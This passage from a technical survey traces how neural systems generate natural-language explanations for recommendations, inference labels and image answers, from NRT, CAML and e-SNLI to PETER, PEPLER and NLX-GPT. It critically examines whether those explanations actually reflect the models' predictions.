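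The joint loss has an additional term that encourages the decoder to use the selected concepts:

$$L = L_r + \lambda_n L_n + \lambda_c L_c + \lambda_l\lVert\Theta\rVert^2, \qquad L_c = \sum_t \max_k\left(-\tau_k \log o_{t,k}\right)$$

$L_r$ is the rating loss, $L_n$ is the usual loss for the reference sentence, and $o_{t,k}$ is the probability of word $k$ at step $t$. The indicator $\tau_k$ is 1 for a selected concept and 0 for any other word. If CAML selects "humor", training makes the decoder more likely to write that word.

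CAML connects its explanation to its rating more closely than NRT does. The selected concept is part of the input to the rating, and the sentence is likely to name it, so the sentence may name something that affected the rating. But the predictor also receives whole reviews and latent factors, and it can give the concept very little weight. As in NRT, the sentence has no effect on the rating, and deleting the decoder would leave the ratings unchanged.

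Chen and colleagues also tested three reduced versions of CAML, a kind of test that was missing for NRT. They trained one version only to predict ratings and another only to write explanations. The third did both tasks but did not select concepts.

| System | RMSE, Electronics | RMSE, Movies & TV | RMSE, Yelp | ROUGE-1, Electronics | ROUGE-1, Movies & TV | ROUGE-1, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
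| NRT | 1.091 | 0.990 | 1.186 | 17.39 | 18.09 | 13.31 |
| CAML, separate tasks | 1.085 | 0.990 | 1.180 | 18.64 | 18.86 | 13.93 |
| CAML without concepts | 1.086 | 0.987 | 1.173 | 19.00 | 19.14 | 14.15 |
| CAML | 1.085 | 0.987 | 1.173 | 19.26 | 19.32 | 14.24 |

Learning to explain did not change the rating error on Electronics, but lowered it by 0.3% on Movies & TV and 0.6% on Yelp. Yelp has the fewest reviews per user, so these results fit the argument that text helps where ratings are scarce, though the effect is small. Most of CAML's lead over NRT in ROUGE-1 remains without joint training, and probably comes from using past reviews as input.

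Selecting concepts changed the rating error by at most 0.001. Individual ratings may still depend on the concepts, since a network can use an input without becoming more accurate. Testing this would require replacing "humor" with another concept and computing the rating again. Chen and colleagues criticised earlier post-hoc explanations because they may not reflect the model's reasoning, but their own evaluation covered only overlap, fluency and usefulness. Three assessors read explanations for 100 test cases and found CAML's more fluent than NRT's and more useful for deciding whether to try an item.

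### Giving less weight to sentences that explain nothing

All these systems imitate customer reviews, but much of what customers write doesn't explain a recommendation. In one review of a satellite navigation device, the customer describes driving across the country every summer and mentions only in passing that the battery lasts and the screen has little glare. In *Generate Natural Language Explanations for Recommendation* (2019), Chen, Chen and colleagues, a different team from CAML's, wanted a generator to learn from sentences like those about the battery and screen, not those about the driving. They also rejected the Amazon summaries used to train NRT, because phrases such as "So good" or "Excellent" are too general to explain anything.

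Their system, HSS, gives each sentence $i$ in a review a weight equal to its share of feature words:

$$\beta_i = \frac{N^{i}_{k}}{N^{i}_{w}}$$

where $N^{i}_{k}$ is the number of feature words in the sentence and $N^{i}_{w}$ the number of all its words. An existing program extracted the feature words from the reviews, 434 for electronics and 518 for beauty products. "Screen" and "memory" are feature words, while "good" and "day" are not. The joint loss becomes

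$$L_r + \sum_i \beta_i L^{s}_{i} + \lambda\left(\lVert U\rVert^2 + \lVert V\rVert^2 + \lVert\Theta\rVert^2\right)$$

with $L^{s}_{i}$ as the text loss for sentence $i$. "The screen is bright" has one feature word out of four and a weight of 0.25. "We drive across the country every summer" has a weight of zero, so the generator learns nothing from it.

Since $L^{s}_{i}$ adds up the losses of all the words in a sentence, multiplying it by $\beta_i$ gives the average loss per word times the number of feature words. A long sentence that mentions the screen once therefore counts about as much as a short one that does. The weight is only a rough guide to whether a sentence gives a reason for the rating. "It stopped working after a week" explains a one-star rating but probably contains no feature word, so its weight would be zero. "I bought this for the screen in the kitchen" would get a positive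 weight because it mentions the screen, even though it doesn't explain a rating.

HSS uses a separate loss for each sentence, so it generates text in two stages. One GRU tracks the whole review and supplies a starting state for each sentence, and a second GRU generates the words. An attention layer over the feature words helps choose each sentence's topic. The starting state depends on the latent factors, the feature words and the previous sentences, but not on the predicted rating. HSS therefore links the rating to the text only through the shared latent factors, without the whole number that connects them in NRT and CAML.

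HSS predicted ratings about as accurately as DeepCoNN, a strong system that reads reviews but doesn't write any. On Electronics the RMSE was 1.090 for HSS and 1.089 for DeepCoNN, and on Beauty it was 1.027 and 1.028. On Electronics, HSS also nearly doubled Att2Seq's BLEU-4 score, from 2.17 to 4.17. It mentioned more of the feature words in the customers' own reviews, but still only 6.74%, compared with 2.16% for Att2Seq. HSS also differs from Att2Seq in its two-stage generator and its attention to feature words, so the comparison doesn't show how much the sentence weights contributed.

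Chen and colleagues give an example in which HSS generated text praising the price and sound of a wireless router. They call this a common problem and suspect that the data contained too few reviews of the item for the network to learn a good vector for it. The sentence weights can't prevent the error because they favour text that mentions features, and "sound" counts as a feature word even when the product is a router.

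Transformers such as PETER and PEPLER later replaced the GRU, but the weighted sum of losses remained in use. Hasan and Ding (2026), in *Contrastive Learning for Aspect Representation towards Explainable Recommendation*, trained their system on such a sum and compared it with NRT and CAML. They weighted the rating loss at 0.5 and the explanation loss at 1. A third loss, also weighted at 1, teaches the network to represent reviews by aspects such as service or cleanliness.

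Hasan and Ding's system reached an RMSE of 0.716 on Yelp, 29% below the best earlier system in their comparison, whereas joint training had lowered CAML's error by less than 1%. The network's input may explain the larger drop. Hasan and Ding state that the network receives the reference explanation only during training, but they state no such limit for the review. If the network also receives a customer's review when it predicts that customer's rating, predicting the rating and writing the explanation both become much easier, because the reference explanation is a sentence from the same review.

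## 2018–2019: Text classifiers that explain their labels

NRT, CAML and HSS could predict ratings without their explanation generators. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built a text classifier that can't work without its explanations, because one network writes the explanation and a second chooses the label from that text alone. They also trained a system on the same data that chooses the label before writing the explanation.

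### The e-SNLI dataset

The task is natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides how they are related. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the label is "contradiction".

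The sentence pairs come from an older dataset, SNLI, in which the premises are photo captions and crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each label. The workers' word choices contain clues to the label. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and "outdoors" mostly in entailments. An earlier study found that a network can choose the right label 67% of the time from the hypothesis alone. Explanations are much harder to guess this way. When Camburu and colleagues gave networks only the hypothesis, the networks got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations.

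Camburu and colleagues collected the explanations by showing crowd workers each pair with its correct label, so the explanations justify a given answer, as in VQA-X. The workers highlighted the words they thought essential and then wrote a sentence using them. For a contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in both the premise and the hypothesis, and for a neutral pair they could highlight only words in the hypothesis. The explanation had to make sense by itself, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women". For the adult with the stick, a worker wrote "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

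Some workers copied both sentences into a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, of which there were 56 according to *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), and replaced the 11% of explanations that closely matched one with newly collected ones. They still counted 9.62% of the explanations as wrong. The error rate was highest for entailment, at 19.55%, partly because workers had to explain everything in the hypothesis that the premise doesn't state, and often explained only one part.

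Hugging Face's dataset card for e-SNLI lists 549,367 pairs for training, 9,842 for validation and 9,824 for testing. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation or test pair has three.

### Predicting first or explaining first

In both designs, an LSTM that reads in both directions turns the premise into a vector $u$ and the hypothesis into a vector $v$. The network combines them into

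$$f = [u;\ v;\ |u-v|;\ u\odot v]$$

In the predict-then-explain design, a classifier chooses the label from $f$. The explanation generator, another LSTM, receives $f$ and the label, which it treats as the first word of its sentence. For the adult with the stick, the information flows like this:

$$\text{premise, hypothesis} \rightarrow f \rightarrow \text{“contradiction”}$$

$$f,\ \text{“contradiction”} \rightarrow \text{“Holds a stick implies using hands …”}$$

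Camburu and colleagues trained a multi-task model with the loss $\alpha L_{label} + (1-\alpha)L_{explanation}$. They set $\alpha$ to 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on the validation set. The explanation is post-hoc, because the classifier never receives it.

In the explain-then-predict design, the generator doesn't receive a label, and a separately trained network reads only the finished sentence:

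$$\text{premise, hypothesis} \rightarrow f \rightarrow \text{“Holds a stick implies using hands …”} \rightarrow \text{“contradiction”}$$

A second version of this design adds attention layers that let the generator use individual words in the premise and hypothesis.

Explaining first works only if the explanation reveals the label, and good explanations don't always do so. If the premise is "A woman is in the park", then "A woman is a person" explains why "A person is in the park" follows, but also why "There is no person in the park" is a contradiction. Such cases are rare in e-SNLI, where a network that read only the human explanations chose the right label for 96.83% of the test pairs. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) repeated this test with a newer language model and reached 97.67%, but only 84.84% and 68.63% on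 two versions of CoS-E, a dataset of explained commonsense questions. They attributed e-SNLI's high figure to the rule that explanations must make sense by themselves.

Camburu and colleagues judged the generated explanations for the first 100 test pairs themselves, giving partial credit for incomplete ones. For the predict-then-explain model, they counted only the 80 pairs it had labeled correctly.

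| System | Label accuracy | BLEU | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | – | – |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 24.14 | 49.80% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 27.58 | 64.27% |

Adding explanations after the label lowers accuracy very little, while explaining first lowers it by over two percentage points. BLEU is again a poor measure of correctness. Camburu and colleagues compared one human explanation with two others for the same pair and got a BLEU score of 22.51. The predict-then-explain system scored practically the same, although only about a third of its explanations were correct.

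Explaining first produced better explanations, but the order may not be the reason. Camburu and colleagues chose the predict-then-explain system's settings for label accuracy, but chose the other two systems' settings for how well they predicted the words of human explanations. They also didn't try attention in the predict-then-explain design. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) later compared the two orders in *NILE* using stronger pretrained networks, and explaining first no longer had an advantage. Their explain-then-predict system labeled 86.22% of examples correctly, and their post-hoc system 91.49%. Annotators judged an average of 71.2 out of 100 explanations correct for the explain-then-predict system and 81.4 for the post-hoc system.

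### What explaining first guarantees

Camburu and colleagues argued that explaining first gives more reason to trust that a model predicted a correct label "for the right reasons". The label depends on the sentence because the second network has no other input. *Tell-and-Answer* had a similar advantage because editing its captions could change its answers. But this dependence doesn't make the sentence a full explanation of the label.

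Kumar and Talukdar object that the generator has to work out the label before it can write an explanation. The explanation's phrasing can then pass the label on to the second network. The accuracy figures support this objection. The second network labeled 96.83% of the pairs correctly from human explanations but only about 82% from generated ones, so most of the wrong labels must come from generated explanations that already pointed to the wrong label.

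The phrasing does differ by label. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019), by Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, shows that the attention version can produce contradictory explanations and lists common patterns in e-SNLI. People often explain an entailment with "X implies Y", a neutral pair with "Just because X, doesn't mean Y", and a contradiction with "One cannot X and Y simultaneously". The earlier filter removed only explanations that copied whole sentences into a template, so these patterns remained. A reader can label "Just because the wug is dax doesn't mean it is blick" as neutral without knowing what the invented words mean, and a network can learn to do the same.

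Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that such patterns aren't necessarily a fault, since "X is another form of Y" is a natural way to explain an entailment. But a correct label doesn't show whether the second network used the sentence's content or only its pattern. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) and *RORA* (2024) therefore correct for labels leaking into the text when they measure the quality of explanations.

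Suppose the generator has learned that "sleeping" in a hypothesis usually means a contradiction. Given a premise about a man playing the guitar and the hypothesis "A man is sleeping", it writes "A man cannot play the guitar and sleep simultaneously." The sentence is true and convincing, and the second network correctly outputs "contradiction". But if the man is lying on a bench with his eyes closed, the generator writes "A man cannot lie on a bench and sleep simultaneously." In both cases, the word "sleeping" determined the pattern of the sentence, and the sentence determined the label. The experiment in which a network saw only the hypothesis shows that a generator needs the premise to write a correct explanation, but the generator could still use the premise to fill in "play the guitar" and the hypothesis to choose the pattern.

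Researchers had found the same weakness in classifiers that first select words from a text and then predict a label from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tried to predict the decisions of such systems from only the positions of the selected words. For one system that classified film reviews as positive or negative, they succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nothing in the system's design prevents it from using the positions as a code, though this result doesn't prove that it did. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, conclude that if nobody understands how the first stage selects its words, accepting them is much like accepting an unexplained prediction. They replaced single words with others of similar meaning, such as "story" with "narrative".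 In cases where the prediction stayed the same, the selection still changed 23% of the time for one system and 34% for another. A first stage that generates a sentence has even more freedom, because it can use words that aren't in the input.

### Checking and editing the explanation

Even so, an explanation that determines the label is more useful to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a two-stage system lets users dispute each stage separately. In the example of the man on the bench, a reader who knows that people do sleep on benches can reject the label because it was based on a false sentence. If a predict-then-explain system wrote the same sentence, the reader couldn't tell whether the label still had a sound basis.

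Researchers can also edit the sentence and run the second network again, but the edit has to change the content while keeping the sentence pattern. Changing "cannot" to "can" alters both. Replacing "lie on a bench" with "play the guitar" keeps the pattern and makes a false statement true. If the label stays the same, as it should when the network uses only patterns, the label didn't depend on whether the sentence was true.

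Kumar and Talukdar built a system, NILE, that makes such tests easier. It has three generators, each trained on human explanations for one label, and for every pair each of them argues for its own label. Another network then reads the premise, the hypothesis and the explanations, and gives each label a score. In the simplest version, it scores each explanation separately:

$$l_x = w^{T}F(\text{premise, hypothesis},\ t_x)$$

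where $t_x$ is the explanation for label $x$. If the network ignored the explanations, all three labels would get the same score. Without explanations, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 33.8%, about what guessing would achieve, so the explanations seemed to matter a great deal.

Kumar and Talukdar then replaced each explanation with a random one that supported the same label but came from a different pair, so an explanation about a stick might accompany a pair about dogs. Accuracy fell only to 88.1%. Presumably the network used the phrasing to identify which label the explanation supported, then used the premise and hypothesis to decide whether that label was right.

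To correct this, they added training examples in which the right explanation had to score higher than a random one for the same label. Accuracy barely changed with the original explanations, at 91.3%, but fell to 35.3% with random ones. The retrained network therefore needs an explanation that belongs to the pair. It may not need a valid one, because it could reject most random explanations by checking whether they mention the same things as the pair. The three generators also remain unexplained.

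### The Generative Explanation Framework

Liu, Yin and Wang (2018), in *Towards Explainable NLP*, kept the usual order but used a second classifier to connect explanation and label during training. Their Generative Explanation Framework (GEF) predicts a long review's rating. An encoder turns the review into a vector $v_e$. From this vector, a predictor computes a probability for each rating, and a generator writes short comments as the explanation.

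The second classifier, $C$, learns beforehand to predict the rating from human-written comments alone. During training, it reads both the generated comments and the reference comments. Liu and colleagues then compare three probabilities for the correct rating. The predictor gives $p_{pred}$, and $C$ gives $p_{gen}$ from the generated comments and $p_{ref}$ from the reference comments. The explanation factor is

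$$EF = |p_{gen} - p_{ref}| + |p_{gen} - p_{pred}|$$

The first term is small if the generated comments point to the correct rating about as strongly as the human ones do, and the second if they point to it about as strongly as the predictor does. With $L$ as the sum of the usual prediction and explanation losses for a review, training minimises

$$L_{final} = \sum (L + L\cdot EF) = \sum (1+EF)\,L$$

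Suppose the correct rating is 4, and $p_{pred}$ is 0.5, $p_{gen}$ is 0.4 and $p_{ref}$ is 0.7. The factor is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the loss for this review is multiplied by 1.4. Liu and colleagues kept the plain $L$ in the sum because $L\cdot EF$ alone could be close to zero for comments that differ greatly from the reference.

This connection is weaker than it may seem. Liu and colleagues don't describe how a gradient could pass from $C$ back through the generated words. If none does, the factor only gives more weight to reviews with large differences, and training still pushes the predictor towards the correct rating and the generator towards the reference comments. The factor also ignores every rating except the correct one. If the correct rating is 4, the second term is zero whenever the predictor and the comments give 4 the same probability, even if the predictor favours 3.5 and the comments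 suggest 2.

Liu and colleagues tested GEF on 13,648 product reviews from the website PCMag and 27,095 airline reviews from Skytrax. The PCMag reviews come with positive, negative and neutral comments and a rating from 1 to 5 in half steps. The Skytrax reviews have an overall rating from 1 to 10, and their "explanation" consists of five further ratings for aspects such as the seats and the food. The last column shows how accurately $C$ predicts the rating from the human explanations.

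| Dataset and base system | Accuracy without GEF | Accuracy with GEF | $C$ with human explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCMag, text generator | 42.58% | 43.67% | 46.73% |
| Skytrax, LSTM | 38.06% | 39.20% | 45.00% |
| Skytrax, convolutional network | 37.06% | 39.02% | 45.00% |

On PCMag, the improvement amounts to about 15 of the 1,356 test reviews, which could easily be chance. Always predicting the most common rating, 4, would be right about 35% of the time. The classifier $C$ is wrong for more than half of the products even when given the human comments, so its output is only a rough guide to the rating a person would infer from them.

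The comments improved slightly, with BLEU-4 rising from 2.2 to 2.6 for positive comments and from 2.2 to 2.9 for negative ones. Liu and colleagues also asked crowd workers which comments fitted the rating better, using 100 products that the systems with and without GEF had both rated correctly. The workers preferred the comments generated with GEF in 51.37% of comparisons and those generated without it in 42.38%.

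After training, the predictor computes the rating from $v_e$ without using the comments, so GEF's explanations are post-hoc. At best, the training makes the comments suggest the same rating as the predictor, but as in NRT, the rating and the text can still depend on different information. The comments can also contradict each other. For a television rated 4, GEF listed "Good black levels" as a strength and "Mediocre black levels" as a weakness, while the human reviewer had mentioned only the weakness. The explanation factor doesn't penalise such errors if the comments, taken together, still suggest the right rating.

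## 2020–2023: Transformers, and "because" inside the sequence

Most explanation generators built before 2020 were recurrent networks, in which everything about the photograph or the customer has to reach the next word through a hidden state. A transformer instead keeps a separate vector for every token. A token is usually a word or part of a word, but it can be anything with a learned vector, including a customer or a hotel. Each layer updates all the vectors by attention:

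$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\Big)V$$

The network computes $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the previous layer's vectors, with one row of length $d$ per token. The product $QK^T$ contains a score for every pair of tokens, and the softmax turns each token's scores into weights for mixing the rows of $V$. The mask $M$ adds 0 to a score where one token may use another, and $-\infty$ where it may not. A text generator needs this mask because it hasn't written the later words yet. If a token has scores of 2 and 1 for two earlier tokens and 3 for a later one, the weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67 without a mask, and 0.73, 0.27 and 0 when the mask rules out the later token.

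With transformers, researchers could put a customer, a product, an answer and an explanation into one sequence and train one network on all of it.

### NETE: one rating, any feature

For recommendations, the step before transformers was a recurrent decoder that could be given a topic to write about. In *Generate Neural Template Explanations for Recommendation*, Li, Zhang and Chen (2020) wanted to make explanations less repetitive. On their restaurant data, another team's system, NRT, wrote "The food is good." both for a customer who had praised the black garlic ramen and for one who had praised the "huge variety of things". Li, Zhang and Chen's system, NETE, wrote "The ramen was delicious." for the first customer.

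NETE's decoder receives a feature word, such as "ramen", along with the user and the item. It contains two GRUs. One reads the previous word, as usual, and produces a state $h^{\alpha}_t$. The other reads the feature at every step and produces $h^{\beta}_t$. A gate $k$ between 0 and 1 mixes them:

$$k = \sigma\big(w_k[\hat{h}^{\alpha}_t;\ \hat{h}^{\beta}_t]\big), \qquad h_t = (1-k)\,h^{\alpha}_t + k\,h^{\beta}_t$$

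where $\hat{h}^{\alpha}_t$ and $\hat{h}^{\beta}_t$ are transformed copies of the two states. A small $k$ produces ordinary sentence words such as "the" and "was", and a large $k$ inserts the feature. The given feature appeared in 71% to 80% of the sentences, depending on the dataset.

A separate network predicts the rating, using its own user and item vectors. The rating affects the explanation only by selecting a learned vector for negative sentiment if it is below 3, or for positive sentiment otherwise. For one hotel with a predicted rating of 3.90, NETE wrote that "the bathroom was large" when the feature was "bathroom", and that the rooms "are large and comfortable" when it was "rooms". The rating network never receives the feature, so NETE can give different reasons for the same rating, none of which affected it.

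The predicted rating does affect the sentence, and sometimes makes it false. One guest gave a hotel four stars and called it "very close to the airport". NETE predicted a rating of 2.76 and, given the feature "airport", generated a negative sentence to match the low rating: "It is not close to the airport."

In the main evaluation, NETE was given the feature from the reference sentence, which the guest wrote after the stay. It scored 3.66 BLEU-4 on hotel reviews, compared with 1.01 for Att2Seq. Li and colleagues also tested a version that predicts the feature by choosing whichever of the item's features is most strongly associated with those in the user's past reviews. That version scored only 0.82. Most of NETE's lead in BLEU-4 therefore came from being given the feature the guest wrote about.

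Li and colleagues also trained NETE's two parts jointly, with shared user and item vectors. The share of distinct sentences on hotel reviews fell from 57% to 2%, and they concluded that joint training makes explanations repetitive. But a year later they traced NRT's identical sentences to the penalty on large parameter values in its loss. The joint version of NETE had such a penalty too, so the penalty, rather than joint training, may have caused the repetition.

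### PETER: users and items as tokens

The same team returned to joint training with a transformer, PETER, which Li, Zhang and Chen (2021) describe in *Personalized Transformer for Explainable Recommendation*. It is small, with two layers, and starts from random parameters. Its input is the sequence

$$[u,\ i,\ e_1,\ e_2,\ \ldots,\ e_n]$$

where $u$ and $i$ are tokens for the user and the item, and $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the words of the explanation. A version called PETER+ also inserts feature words after $i$. Each word can use the user, the item and the words before it. The mask has one exception to the left-to-right rule, which is that the user token can also use the item token after it.

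A plain transformer given this kind of input wrote practically the same sentence for every user and item in a dataset. A review may contain hundreds of words but belongs to only one user and one item, so each user or item token is very rare compared with the words. The network learned to rely on the marker that opens the sentence and to ignore the user and item tokens. Word-overlap scores barely reflected the problem. On hotel reviews, the plain transformer scored 15.88 on ROUGE-1 and PETER scored 16.48.

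PETER's remedy is an extra task called context prediction. From the final vector at the item's position, the network has to predict all the words of the explanation at once, in no particular order:

$$L_c = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log c_2(e_t)$$

Here $c_2(e_t)$ is the probability that this position assigns to the word $e_t$. Its only inputs are the user and the item, so the network can do better than guessing common words only by storing information about the user and the item in their vectors. NRT's review-word model had a similar purpose. For one hotel, the 15 most likely words included "pool" and "nice" along with "the" and "and", and PETER wrote "the pool area is nice and the gym is very well equipped". The guest had written about the rooms and the bathtub.

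The rating comes from the final vector $s_1$ at the user's position, through a small network with one hidden layer:

$$\hat{r} = w^{T}\sigma(W s_1 + b) + b_r$$

With $L_e$ for the usual explanation loss and $L_r$ for the squared rating error, the joint loss is

$$L = 1.0\,L_e + 1.0\,L_c + 0.1\,L_r$$

Li and colleagues tested what each part contributed, using the hotel reviews:

| Version | Distinct sentences | BLEU-4 | RMSE |
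|---|---|---|---|
| PETER | 8% | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| Without context prediction | 1% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Without the rating loss | 10% | 1.15 | 3.23 |
| With an ordinary left-to-right mask | 12% | 1.11 | 0.87 |

The sentences differ because of context prediction, although 8% is still a low share. With the ordinary mask, the user token can't attend to the item, so the rating can depend only on the user. Even so, the error rises only from 0.81 to 0.87.

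The table also shows no evidence that predicting ratings and writing explanations help each other. The text scores slightly better without the rating loss, and the ratings are slightly more accurate without context prediction. The RMSE of 3.23 only means that the rating output was untrained.

The decoders of NRT and NETE receive the predicted rating in some form, but PETER generates its words without it. The words can use the user's vector from earlier layers, but not $s_1$, the final vector from which PETER predicts the rating. The mask also prevents the user and item tokens from using the words, so the sentence can't affect the rating.

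### PEPLER: GPT-2 with a user and an item as its prompt

GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text, could write fluently but had no information about individual customers. In *Personalized Prompt Learning for Explainable Recommendation*, Li, Zhang and Chen (2022) adapted the smallest version of GPT-2 to write explanations. They tried two kinds of prompt, the input that comes before the text the model writes.

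The simpler kind of prompt is a list of feature words. If a user's past reviews mention the gym, bathroom and breakfast, and reviews of the hotel mention the gym, breakfast, subway and Wi-Fi, a four-word prompt is "gym breakfast bathroom subway". The shared features come first, and others fill the remaining places. This discards information about the individual user, since many people care about gyms and breakfast. The main version of PEPLER therefore gives GPT-2 two learned vectors, one for the user and one for the item, in place of word vectors.

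These vectors start as random numbers, while GPT-2's parameters are already well trained. PEPLER deals with this in two stages. It first freezes GPT-2's parameters $\Theta_{LM}$ and trains only the prompt vectors $\Theta_P$, and then trains everything together:

$$\min_{\Theta_P} L_C \quad\text{followed by}\quad \min_{\Theta_{LM},\,\Theta_P} L_C$$

where $L_C$ is the usual loss for the explanation's words. Training everything from the start gave lower BLEU-4 scores, and so did keeping GPT-2 frozen throughout. The learning rate also had to be small. At 0.01, whether or not the prompt vectors had been trained first, BLEU-4 fell almost to zero, presumably because the large steps destroyed what GPT-2 had learned.

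This default version doesn't predict ratings at all. Li and colleagues also tried rating prediction as a substitute for the first stage, with the loss

$$L_C + \lambda L_R$$

In one variant, the predicted rating is the inner product of the user and item vectors, so training on ratings adjusts these vectors to reflect which users and items go together. Li and colleagues call this regularisation because the ratings are there to improve the text. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the text on hotel reviews scored best, but the predicted ratings became much less accurate. They suggest using a different recommender for the ratings in practice. The same explanation would then accompany a prediction from a network that had no part in generating it.

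### NLX-GPT: answer and explanation as one text

As systems for answering questions about images moved to transformers, Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) argued in *NLX-GPT* that a faithful explanation should come from the same model as the answer. They objected to systems such as Kayser and colleagues' e-UG, which used GPT-2 to explain the answers of a separate vision-language model. They called the two models "completely independent" and said this disconnects the explanation from the reasoning behind the answer. This overstates the separation, since by their own account the answering model also passes its internal features to the explaining model, though the explaining model had no part in computing the answer.

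NLX-GPT has an image encoder, taken from an existing model called CLIP and kept frozen, and a smaller version of GPT-2 as its decoder. Sammani and colleagues first trained the decoder to write captions and then trained it on explanation datasets such as VQA-X and ACT-X. The decoder's training text has a fixed form, which Sammani and Deligiannis print in a later paper:

$$\textit{question}\ \text{ the answer is }\ \textit{answer}\ \text{ because }\ \textit{explanation}$$

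For example, NLX-GPT answered "Is it raining?" with "yes because the ground is wet and people are using umbrellas". There is no separate classifier. The answer is simply the first word or two of the text that the decoder generates, and one loss covers everything it has to write:

$$L = -\sum_{t}\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1},\ \text{image})$$

In NLX-GPT, the word "because" is part of the text that the network learns to continue. Earlier, Hendricks and colleagues had added it to the front of finished descriptions, and Park and colleagues had used it to prompt their annotators.

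The loss has no weights for the two tasks, so the explanation can outweigh the short answer, much as the tips could outweigh the ratings in NRT. In the supplement to *NLX-GPT* (2022), Sammani and colleagues suspect that treating all words equally is one reason the model sometimes gives a right answer with a wrong explanation. They tried giving answer words more weight, but it didn't help.

The results were much better than those of earlier systems. In this table, the CIDEr scores cover all test cases, but people rated only explanations for correct answers.

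| System | VQA-X, CIDEr | VQA-X, human rating | ACT-X, CIDEr | ACT-X, as good as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 71.3 | 65.4 | 22.0 | 38.2% |
| Wu and Mooney | 88.8 | 63.2 | – | – |
| e-UG | – | 71.5 | – | – |
| NLX-GPT | 97.2 | 83.2 | 74.9 | 89.0% |

The rating of 83.2 is close to the 84.5 Kayser and colleagues found for human explanations, though the raters were different. The two percentages for ACT-X are less comparable, because each PJ-X explanation needed the agreement of two out of three judges, while a single annotator judged each NLX-GPT explanation.

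It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from joining the answer and the explanation. Sammani and colleagues tested different image encoders in models without the caption training, scoring only explanations for correct answers. CIDEr was 81.6 with an older encoder and 108.5 with CLIP's. With features for individual objects, it was 101.1, still well above the 87.0 of Wu and Mooney's system, which also uses such features. There is no comparison with the same encoder and decoder trained as two separate models, which would settle the question.

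### Two measures that need no reference sentence

Sammani and colleagues also proposed two measures that don't rely on word overlap. In one, called explain-predict, a separate language model reads the question and the explanation, without the image or the answer, and has to work out the answer. From "what animal is this?" and "it has a long neck and black spots", it should get "giraffe". This model does the job of Camburu and colleagues' second network, but as a test of the system instead of a part of it.

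| Dataset | Answer recovered from human explanations | From NLX-GPT's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 86.35% | 77.82% |
| ACT-X | 65.09% | 48.14% |

Like Park and colleagues' guessing study, the measure shows how well an explanation reveals an answer, not what caused the answer.

The retrieval-based attack tests whether NLX-GPT repeats stock explanations. For a question such as "is this a healthy meal?", CLIP finds several fitting images, NLX-GPT explains its answer for each, and another model measures how similar the explanations are. On VQA-X, the average similarity was 47.84 for five images per question, where lower is better. This score is hard to interpret because Sammani and colleagues report no other system's score, and similar pictures may deserve similar explanations. On ACT-X, where the test looks for pictures similar to a given one, the score fell from 63.78 with five pictures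 to 48.19 with fifteen, probably because the additional pictures were less alike.

### Asking one model for an answer, an explanation or both

By 2023, researchers were training one model on several explanation tasks at once. In *Uni-NLX*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023) used the "because" format for seven datasets with about a million examples. Where a dataset had no questions, they added one, such as "What category is this?"

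The explanations in their new image classification dataset may not describe the particular picture they accompany. ChatGPT wrote 50 descriptions for each of 1,000 categories from the category's name alone, and Sammani and Deligiannis attached each training description to three photographs. The model explained its label "robin" partly by saying that the bird is about 9 to 11 inches long, which a photograph of a robin can't show by itself. That sentence defines the species, as did those that Hendricks and colleagues' definition model wrote in 2016.

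The 2022 paper called NLX-GPT's explanations faithful. In a footnote to the later paper, Sammani and Deligiannis define "explanations" much more cautiously, as "supplementary information concerning the predicted outcome" rather than a description of a model's underlying decision process.

Whitehouse, Weyde and Madhyastha (2023), in *Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations*, borrowed a method from machine translation, where an artificial token at the start of the input specifies the language to translate into. Their system, UMAE, builds on OFA, an existing model for images and text. It uses one token for generating an answer, another for explaining a given answer, and a third for doing both together. The model learns from examples which output each token stands for.

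When Whitehouse and colleagues gave the original OFA the prompt "this is because", it mostly produced "yes", "no" or a short phrase. A model continues "because" with an explanation only if it has learned what people write after that word.

Whitehouse and colleagues compared UMAE with two separate copies of OFA, one trained to answer and one to explain. On A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge, they scored explanations for 770 questions that all the models had answered correctly. The CIDEr score was 66.7 for the separate models, 78.0 for UMAE trained only on A-OKVQA, and 84.1 for UMAE trained on three datasets. Learning to explain barely changed answer accuracy. UMAE trained only on A-OKVQA chose the right option 73.97% of the time, compared with 74.32% for the copy of OFA trained only to answer.

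The researchers had expected that generating the answer and explanation together would make them more consistent, but they note that people would still have to judge whether such explanations are better than those generated for a supplied answer.

### What "because" does to the next words

For an image and question $x$, an answer $a$ and an explanation $e$, the probability of NLX-GPT's whole text is

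$$p(a, e \mid x) = p(a \mid x)\;p(e \mid x, a)$$

This is the same order as in Camburu and colleagues' predict-then-explain system, so the explanation is again post-hoc and can't change the answer.

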